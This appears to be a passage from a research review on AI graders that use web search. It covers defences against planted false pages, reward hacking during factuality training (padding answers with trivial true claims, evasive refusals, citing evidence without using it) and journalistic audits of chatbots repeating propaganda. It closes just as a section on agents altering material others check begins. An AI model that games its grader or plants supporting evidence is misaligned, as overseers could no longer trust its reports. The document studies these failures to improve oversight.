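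Tests that changed only the apparent source of a false claim give the clearest sign that weighting sources could help. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 gave up 84% of its right answers when the false claim appeared in a trade publication and 54% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. Gemini Deep Research adopted 54% of false conclusions attributed to apparently authoritative institutions and 8% of those attributed to obscure ones. But these attributions were part of the false documents. Weighting protects an overseer only if it depends on something the page's author can't fake, such as the web address of a known publisher.

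*ReliableRAG* (2026) scores documents for credibility in two settings. In the ideal setting, every Wikipedia document gets a 10 and every false document gets a 1. In the other, a model assigns the scores. The ideal setting gives only an upper limit on performance, because nobody running a real overseer knows which pages are false.

Weighting search results by how trusted the publisher is reduces coverage of subjects that trusted publishers have not written about. A blog may be the first or only place to report a fault in a new piece of software, and a general-purpose weight would push it down the list.

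### Tracing copies to one origin

Metales and colleagues tested a filter that shows the judge only the earliest report from each group of copies. It finds copies by comparing overlapping sequences of five words. In a simulated news stream, the filter lowered the judges' acceptance rate by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied false claims and by no more than 4.2 points on average for true claims.

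The word comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the reworded ones. A second test therefore checks the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report, and counts the report as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are new. This caught 81–91% of reworded copies, depending on which model had reworded them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. When both tests were used on about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded ones and 34% for the copies that were hardest to recognise. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

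These are the best results for any of the protections, but the filter recognised only 17% of real articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. The filter also does nothing when separate sources agree to make the same false claim without copying each other.

A simple count of sources can't replace the judge either. If the filter misses 8% of reprints, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and a missed reprint looks like a second source. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources accepted 57% of the copied false claims.

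Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a text was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) groups records by source before the model reads them, so the outcome does not depend on the model detecting the repetition.

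An overseer can also apply the idea to another system's work. The grader in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks where each source cited by a search agent originally got its evidence, and fails the agent if all the sources share one origin. The grader has to infer the origins from the text, so it may miss a reworked press release, as the filter does.

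### Frozen, curated and dated collections

A frozen collection is a fixed copy of a set of documents. Nobody can add or change pages after it is frozen, but any false pages already inside remain. The single false document in *DRNOISE* did its damage inside a frozen collection, which the researchers used to keep the comparison fair, not to protect against false documents.

Curation goes further by choosing which evidence the overseer sees, and curated fact-checks greatly improved verdicts on familiar claims. Limiting an overseer to a closed collection guards well against accepting false claims, but it also makes the overseer reject true ones that the collection leaves out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested the narrowest kind of collection, a list of accepted answers. Of the 624 answers marked, graders that used only the list passed 5 wrong ones and rejected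 66 right ones, mostly because the list was incomplete. On 26 right answers that had been marked wrong using the list, graders with only the list gave average scores of about 0.3, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

A dated snapshot holds only pages from before a certain day. If that day is before the judged system produced its answer, the system cannot have planted a page in the snapshot in response to being checked, although older false pages remain. None of these experiments measured how much protection this gives. The drawback is clearer, since the date filter that Lu and Setiawan tested left many claims with little or no evidence. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o a news search to rate PolitiFact's claims. GPT-4o seemed to do worse overall with the search than without it, but it did much better on claims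 from 2024, apparently because the search had news from that year.

### Comparing the verdict with and without search

An overseer can give one verdict from memory and another after searching, then look more closely if the verdict changes. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy on their questions by taking into account the model's confidence in each answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tried ten ways of telling whether a model took a claim from its documents or from memory. Comparing the model's output with and without the documents worked best, but acting on that signal did not make its citations more honest.

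When a page changes a model's verdict, the page may be false or the model's memory may be out of date. In Metales and colleagues' tests on well-known facts, phi4 accepted 7% of false statements without any report and 24% after three copies of one. It accepted 5% and 20% of true updates to such facts under the same conditions. Relying on its memory, it rejected most of the true updates along with most of the false statements. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found the same strictness in two judges that decided which claims a model should learn. Letting claims with good source evidence bypass the judge more than doubled the number of true updates learned, and no false claims got through the bypass, but a corrupted source would remove that advantage.

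### Abstaining when the evidence conflicts

An overseer could abstain whenever its sources disagree, as well as when it is unsure. Models seldom do this unprompted. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models the option "Can't be answered" for conflicts the models could not resolve. Without source labels, 12 of the 13 gave that option an average probability below 50%, and eight gave it less than 10%.

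Having judges list conflicting evidence is not enough to stop them from taking a side. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they took a side on a claim with conflicting evidence, most of them had usually listed evidence for the other side too. A developer could instead have a program block the verdict whenever both lists contain evidence. That would leave many claims without a verdict, because anyone could block a verdict on a true claim by publishing one page against it.

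The rule also fails when only the false side is visible. When phi4 was allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims about invented people after one report. After three copies of the same report, it answered "unsure" for 4% and accepted the rest.

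## Training experiments that reward answers a search confirms

The graders described so far scored answers from models that did not learn from the scores. When the scores are used as a reward, training adjusts the model to score higher. Since 2025, several groups have used search-based graders this way to make models more accurate.

### How a small error rate can grow

Suppose a grader rejects all of a model's wrong answers except the 5% that bury a false date in a long list. During training, the model writes many versions of each answer. The versions with long lists earn reward more often, so the model learns to write more of them. If half of its wrong answers eventually take this form, the grader accepts 50% of them, even though the grader has not changed. If the grader's mistakes had been random, no style of writing would have triggered them, and the rate would have stayed at 5%.

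*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic grader errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites work in which random errors in up to 15% of rewards did little damage. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a grader that consistently rejected certain right answers affected training much as random noise does, but one that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could make progress stall or performance collapse. A grader's error rate on an ordinary test is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

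Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such errors grow. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria without searching. At regular checkpoints, three frontier models marked the same answers. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited as the grader, all three models rejected 39% at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no rise over training. Both graders tended to credit a criterion when an answer met only part of it, implied it without stating it, or only touched on the subject.

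Even with a stronger grader, judges who ignored the criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, which had become less factually correct and less relevant. The trained model's gains had come mostly from including more of what the criteria required. A search-based reward penalises false statements directly.

### From a question to a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used live Google searches while training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 questions.

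1. The model reasons privately and writes four answers to a question. It has no search engine and relies on memory.
2. A larger model splits each answer into claims and checks each one against Google results, much as SAFE does.
3. If the results support *F* of the answer's *T* claims, the answer earns *F* / (*T* + 1).
4. The training program compares each reward with the average of the four. It adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

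Suppose the four answers have 12 of 20, 8 of 10, 5 of 5 and 1 of 1 claims supported. Their rewards are 0.57, 0.73, 0.83 and 0.50. The average is 0.66, so training makes the model more likely to give answers like the second and third. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer whose only claim is supported gets just 0.50, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, gets 0.98.

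The existing software for step 2, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel.

Across six sets of questions, training raised the share of claims that the search supported from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. Nearly half of the increase in the share came from a preliminary step in which the model imitated the most accurate of ten sample answers to each question. That step raised the share to 55.9% but cut the average number of supported claims to 17.5.

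### True statements that miss the point

When the developers rewarded accuracy alone, the model learned to give answers that were accurate but not useful. In an early run, someone asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore tried adding two rewards: a small one for the number of supported claims, and one of 0.1 whenever the original Llama model, judging without search, preferred the new answer to its own. The table shows the effects. GPT-4o decided the win rate by comparing each answer with the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

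| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, relevance and detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
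| Accuracy, relevance and ten times the detail reward | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail made the problem worse, because a model can easily add true claims by stating general facts. Rewarding relevance fixed it and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The researchers present a reward with all three parts, but they set the weight on detail to zero for their main model.

They also warn that rewarding accuracy alone tends to shorten answers. The number of supported claims did not fall here, perhaps partly because the formula gives very short answers a low reward.

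The accuracy figures also came from VeriScore, although the evaluation used the original version, which runs on different models. No people checked the answers. A model that had learned to exploit how VeriScore interprets search results could therefore look more accurate than it was.

### No reward for an answer with an error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if a grader finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with easy true claims therefore can't make up for false ones. If an answer has five true and five false claims, adding ten easy true ones raises its accuracy from 50% to 75%, but it still scores 0.

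The reward also encourages the model to leave out claims it is unsure of. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being right halves an answer's chance of passing, while adding one with a 99% chance barely lowers it. The chance of passing also falls as the number of claims grows. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time.

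The researchers compared this reward with VeriScore and with a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10 without search. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures the quality of chat answers, and the last column gives the average score on ten tests, including AlpacaEval, that cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
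|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary, with retrieved documents | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were similar, with wrong claims in long answers falling from 66.2% to 37.7% under the binary reward. The researchers stopped training if any skill fell by more than 10%, which may have helped preserve the other skills.

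In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the model had mostly dropped false claims. On short questions, it learned to say "I don't know". The published rates imply that, out of 100 questions from PopQA, a set about mostly obscure subjects, right answers fell from about 20 to 18, wrong answers from 71 to 27, and refusals rose from about 8 to 55. When the researchers made the model guess, it was right about as often as before training, so it had become better at holding back when it didn't know the answer but had not learned new facts.

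The short questions have answer keys, so the drop in wrong answers on them can't be explained by the model exploiting the search-based grader. These results are therefore stronger evidence than those that depend on another automated fact-checker.

Saying "I don't know" always earns the full reward. To keep the model from saying it every time, training also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty restored their quality.

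The rewards also differ in how they treat a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. VeriScore counts it as unsupported. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The binary reward does not penalize such a claim, so a model could in principle invent details too obscure for any document to contradict. Inventing details does not seem to have been the main effect, because the evaluation of long answers counted claims as correct only if the evidence supported them.

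### How much the search contributed

Training against the judge without search slightly increased the share of wrong claims in long answers, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of search. That judge rated general quality, while the other two graders checked only for factual support or errors. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score it gave by just 0.1 out of 10. A grader relying only on memory might have done better if it had been told to look for errors.

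Retrieved evidence also did not by itself stop the model from exploiting the reward. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had the same grader read the same documents but give a factuality score from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the styles to which the grader gave higher scores. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model added correct but less relevant statements.

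A cheaper approach is to train a substitute for the grader that searches. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, then trained small classifiers to predict its verdicts from the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B. Rewards from the classifiers cost about a ninetieth as much as Gemini's. The complete system, which also flagged doubtful claims and had the model correct them, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Because the classifiers don't use outside evidence, they are likely to miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

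### A less encouraging repeat

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary one. They measured an F1 score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target, so a model can't raise its score much by saying very little.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
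|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama improved clearly, but the two smaller Qwen models did not. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier biography results. There, Qwen3-8B dropped false claims and kept nearly all the true ones, which should have raised the score. Luo and colleagues used different training questions, which may explain some of the difference. The large gains on Qwen models may therefore depend on details of the training.

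The paper's own method uses search to prepare training examples rather than to set rewards. A search-based checker labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removes or softens any part of the answer that depends on unreliable steps, and the model learns from the labelled reasoning and revised answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 and Llama's to 71.8.

### Padding and caution in a medical model

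*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a much larger medical model, with 235 billion parameters. Its developers combined a reward for meeting medical criteria with a penalty for claims that a search of medical sources refuted or could not settle. They identify two ways for a model to exploit a simple penalty. It can lower its error rate by adding trivial true claims. For example, if two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. It can also become so cautious that it says little of use.

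To discourage caution, the developers apply almost no factual penalty to answers that score below 0.75 on the medical criteria, and nearly the full penalty to those above 0.95. To prevent dilution, they group claims that repeat each other, which stops a model from padding with paraphrases, and weight each group by how closely it matches some sentence in the answer. But by the published formula, an irrelevant fact in its own sentence would still get a high weight, so there is less protection against padding with new trivia.

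The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of unsettled claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The error rates come from a stricter version of the checker used in training, so they may leave out mistakes that both versions fail to catch. The developers also tested what the model knew internally, and they conclude that training mainly stopped it from contradicting its own knowledge. This agrees with the PopQA results.

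Searching for every claim would have been too slow, so the training checker reused earlier verdicts on similar claims, which cut searches by about 85%. The developers acknowledge that the checker could confuse claims with slightly different drug doses. It could then give a claim with the wrong dose the verdict from a claim with the right one, and a model might learn to exploit this systematic error.

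### Citing evidence without using it

Models that do their own searching can also exploit a reward by answering without relying on what they find. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined search agents rewarded only for correctly formatted tool calls and right answers. The agents came to use a few tools out of habit, and their reasoning often did not depend on what the tools returned. Meaningful changes to the search results did not change their answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that rewards based only on the final answer leave shortcuts and false claims unpunished, and it adds rewards for cited evidence.

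Ma and colleagues added three rewards:

- After each search, the agent has to say whether the results helped and cite the useful ones. It earns reward if its citations are valid, but a valid citation need not support anything.
- The training program sometimes replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that they are helpful.
- GPT-4o-mini scores how well the cited passages support the final answer.

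An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with these rewards got 67.2% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 61.7% for an agent with the same tools and only the ordinary rewards. On another set of questions that require several facts, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. Without the third reward, training became unstable and often collapsed. These scores measure whether the answers are right, not whether the citations support them. GPT-4o-mini is also the grader whose errors grew so much in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

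The second reward has a counterpart for cases where the agent says the search results did not help. The program may then insert a plausible but possibly false passage written by a language model and reward the agent for becoming more confident in the results. This teaches the agent to respond to what it reads, but it might also make the agent easier to mislead with a planted page.

### Evidence the models could not change

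The models in these experiments could all exploit how a grader read its evidence, but they had no evident way to alter that evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages per question before training began. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues searched the live web, but their model only wrote answers and could not publish anything. Ma and colleagues' agents could retrieve information with tools but not edit it. The results therefore can't show whether a model with write access would learn to plant support for its claims.

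False or misleading pages already on the web pose a different risk, which saving the pages in advance would not remove. If search extracts misled a grader during training, as they misled SAFE about *City of God*, the grader would reward the model for repeating a false claim, and an evaluation that used the same search could count that claim as correct.

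## Audits of search-enabled systems in public and laboratory use

AI companies connected many of their chatbots to live web search during 2024 and 2025, and journalists have since tested how the chatbots handle the news. These audits mostly cover systems that answer the public's questions, not systems that check other AI systems. But a chatbot judging whether a story is true does much the same job as an AI grader with a search engine, and it searches the open web, where some people deliberately publish false stories.

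### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits about ten leading chatbots. Its analysts pick ten false claims spreading online and write three prompts for each. According to Euronews (2025), one prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one is malicious, designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard counts how many of each chatbot's 30 responses repeat the false claim, how many debunk it and how many give no answer.

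NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and attributes the rise in false claims to web search. The table adds the audits for June 2025, from NewsGuard (2025), and July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes prompts the chatbots did not answer.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked the claim | Debunks as a share of answers given |
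|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 74% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

Over the year, the chatbots' false answers nearly doubled, but their correct answers also rose. Per 100 prompts, they gave 14 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, because they answered 31 prompts that they would previously have declined. If their results on the other 69 were unchanged, they got 45% of the newly answered prompts right, well below the 74% they got right among the prompts they answered in 2024. However, the prompts they declined that year may have been harder. A chatbot without search often can't know about last week's news, so it is sensible for it to decline. With search, it can find an answer, which may be true or false.

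Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good, 2024 scores 33 (51 − 18) and 2025 scores 30 (65 − 35). If it does twice as much harm, 2024 scores 15 and 2025 scores −5. A developer who uses a grader to keep errors out of training data would probably prefer the 2024 pattern and send the unanswered cases to a person.

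The monthly figures make the one-year comparison look less reliable. The rate of false claims rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. The set of chatbots changed slightly, but the more likely reason for the jump is that NewsGuard picks new claims each time, and some are harder than others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, about the same as in June 2025.

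Results for single chatbots are even less precise, because one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. In the August 2025 figures reported by The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 3 of 30 answers (10%) and Inflection's chatbot did so in 17. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% a year later. Harder claims, a changed model or more false pages on the web may explain the decline, but gaining search can't, because Perplexity had been a search product since its launch in 2022.

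The audit has two limits as a measure of how well chatbots check claims. Every claim is false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the results don't show how often chatbots reject true news. A chatbot that gives a false answer to the malicious prompt may also be following instructions rather than being deceived. In a separate audit, *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to produce false claims, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests more than whether they can tell true from false. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

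NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. NewsGuard (2025) says in its press release that its data are used to fine-tune AI models and provide guardrails for them, so it stands to gain if developers think their chatbots need help with false news.

The individual cases are still useful evidence that planted pages reach chatbots in ordinary use. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had invented it. The Decoder traces the story to the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that flood the web with material for AI systems to pick up. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Blocking a list of sites doesn't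 help much if the same publisher can post elsewhere.

### Chatbots compared with a page of search results

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and four search engines.

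In an NPR test of how well AI chatbots and search engines spot foreign propaganda, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed completely in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed completely in 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). Roughly 30 chatbot answers were partly right. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

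The standard for search pages was lenient: a page passed if at least one relevant result did not uncritically repeat the falsehood, even if a reader might have clicked on another. The chatbots still failed less often, which suggests that they filtered out some of the bad material they found, or had information from training that cast doubt on it. In one case, ChatGPT noted that the figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data.

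Search alone did not guarantee accurate answers. The AI summaries above ordinary search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

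NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successful debunks. These sources may have misled Claude, but a lack of reliable coverage could also explain the pattern, since it would tend to lead to both more propaganda in the search results and more wrong answers.

### What happens after a fact-check appears

Some of the chatbots' success may come from finding a published verdict, as it probably did on PolitiFact's claims. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other outlets also cover, so their articles may not account for the whole difference. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) had a model reword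 100 claims from fact-checking articles to make the articles harder for chatbots to find.

The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots about the same claims before and after it published its own fact-checks, and some of the chatbots' mistakes persisted (Full Fact, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro still identified a video of a march in September 2025 as footage of a different march in May 2026, and Grok still described an AI-generated video of a protest as real. Most of the errors Full Fact lists concern images and videos, where a chatbot may not have the right words to search for. The list doesn't measure how often the chatbots were right, but it shows that they sometimes get a claim wrong even when a correct article is on the web.

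### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), another large audit, used ordinary questions instead of false claims. The EBU and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

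They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the commonest, at 31%, which included citing pages that did not support the claim, giving no sources and making claims about sources that nobody could verify. Another 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy and 14% lacked important context. (An answer could have several problems.)

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems | Any significant problem |
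|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

All four assistants had about the same rate of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, even though Gemini's sourcing was far worse than Copilot's. An overseer that judged these answers by their citations would therefore have ranked the assistants wrongly on accuracy. The wording of the test may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse than it usually is. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything.

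A grader that searches could also make several of these mistakes. Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. Another answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it treated the lack of coverage as a denial and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

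The broadcasters are not neutral judges of companies that use their journalism, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian publishers suing OpenAI. But they took some care to be fair. They removed the blocks that normally keep AI assistants off many of their sites, which gave the assistants better access to reliable news than usual. Staff also checked every significant problem the journalists recorded.

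The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. Refusals also fell, from 13 of 362 answers to one of 237. In NewsGuard's comparison, false answers became more common as refusals fell, but the assistants the BBC tested made fewer serious mistakes. They had rarely refused in the first round, so the drop in refusals added few answers that could be wrong.

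In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the broadcasters' figures, although those figures describe products built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a newer study, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's questions and criteria differ from the broadcasters', so the higher figure doesn't mean that chatbots got worse.

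Citations can also hide where information came from. The *Columbia Journalism Review* tested eight AI search tools and reported in *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* that they invented links and cited copied versions of articles. An overseer might count these copies as separate sources.

### What an audit can't separate

None of these audits can isolate the effect of search. Between NewsGuard's two August audits, companies gave their chatbots web access but also replaced the underlying models and made the chatbots more willing to answer. NewsGuard also replaced the claims it tested, and propagandists had another year to publish. The BBC's first round used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used free ones. The second round's questions also covered fewer developing stories, which are harder for assistants. NPR compared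 products on a single occasion and included no chatbots without search.

A cleaner test would ask the same model the same questions on the same day, with and without search. The experiments with graders came much closer to this, and most found that search helped. But those graders were mainly tested on trivia and general knowledge, while the auditors deliberately chose subjects on which the web contains false stories. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reasonably suggests that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts and more likely to spread falsehoods on others. The audits show that search-enabled chatbots still repeat false news fairly often, but not how often the same chatbots would have done so without search.

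### Grok as a fact-checker on X

On the social network X, people can ask the chatbot Grok about a post by mentioning Grok in a reply. Volunteers can also write Community Notes, which X shows publicly only if enough contributors with differing views rate them helpful. The two systems cover very different numbers of posts.

*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Of these, 84.4% had no Community Note, displayed or undisplayed. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, and half of its answers arrived within 59 seconds. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined a wider range of requests across 69,157 posts and also found little overlap with Community Notes.

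Grok also readily tells users that a post is true, which the notes can't do. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X never displays notes of that kind. The posts Grok judged true received about half of all the likes in the sample. If Grok wrongly confirms a post, users may see no human verdict that contradicts it.

These figures measure speed and coverage, not accuracy. Speed may even make accuracy harder. NewsGuard warned in its June 2025 audit that false claims can spread widely before chatbots can find accurate reporting, and a reply within a minute will often come before that reporting is available. In examples from Full Fact that illustrate this risk, Grok said that footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia had been filmed in Tel Aviv, and described a fabricated image of people forming a chain around a power plant in Iran as real. To estimate Grok's accuracy properly,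 professional fact-checkers would need to judge a random sample of its replies, including those that called a post true.

### Graders inside laboratories

AI companies use search-enabled graders to count factual errors in their own models' answers. OpenAI described one in its GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report published with the model in August 2025. The grader, which had web access, picked out factual claims and marked them right or wrong. Human raters independently assessed the same claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the raters did.

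An agreement of 75% is compatible with a very good grader or a poor one. Suppose both mark 100 claims as true or false:

- If the grader makes 5 mistakes and the person makes 20 on other claims, they disagree on 25.
- If the grader makes the 20 mistakes and the person makes the 5, they also disagree on 25.
- If they make the same 20 mistakes, and the grader makes 15 more while the person makes 10 more, they still disagree on 25. The grader is then right only 65% of the time.

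Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases. Someone more reliable has to examine the disagreements, as OpenAI's staff did, to tell the first case from the second. As with SAFE, this can't reveal mistakes that both sides made, so a reviewer also has to check a sample of the agreements. Preferably, the reviewer should not know which verdict came from the grader. Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in wrong answers while researching them, and a reviewer who reads a grader's fluent explanation first could make a similar mistake.

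When a grader and a human rater use the same search engine, they are quite likely to share mistakes. If the top results repeat a false claim, both may accept it, which would raise their agreement. High agreement on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how a grader would handle planted pages.

The human raters also judged only the claims that the grader had picked out, so a false statement that the grader overlooked would not be counted as an error. A validation in which people listed the errors in whole answers would catch such omissions.

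Researchers studying persuasion use a similar two-step grader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o finds the checkable claims in a chatbot's messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scores each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The procedure comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had two professional fact-checkers assess a sample of messages to validate it. Professionals are a better standard than crowd workers, although they also often disagree.

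In the 2025 study, the grader rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the chatbot was told to persuade people with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same grader marked both sets, so a constant bias towards strictness or leniency would affect both figures, and the gap between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone. The comparison could still mislead if the instruction to use facts led the chatbot to make more obscure claims, which a search is less likely to confirm. The later researchers ran all their checks against the web on 1 August 2026, so a repeat might give some messages different scores because the web has changed.

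## Incidents in which AI agents altered what others would read or check

In 2026, AI agents with wider access than the models in those training experiments changed material that other agents, people or test programs relied on. The four cases below come from tests and experiments by developers or researchers, not from ordinary product use.

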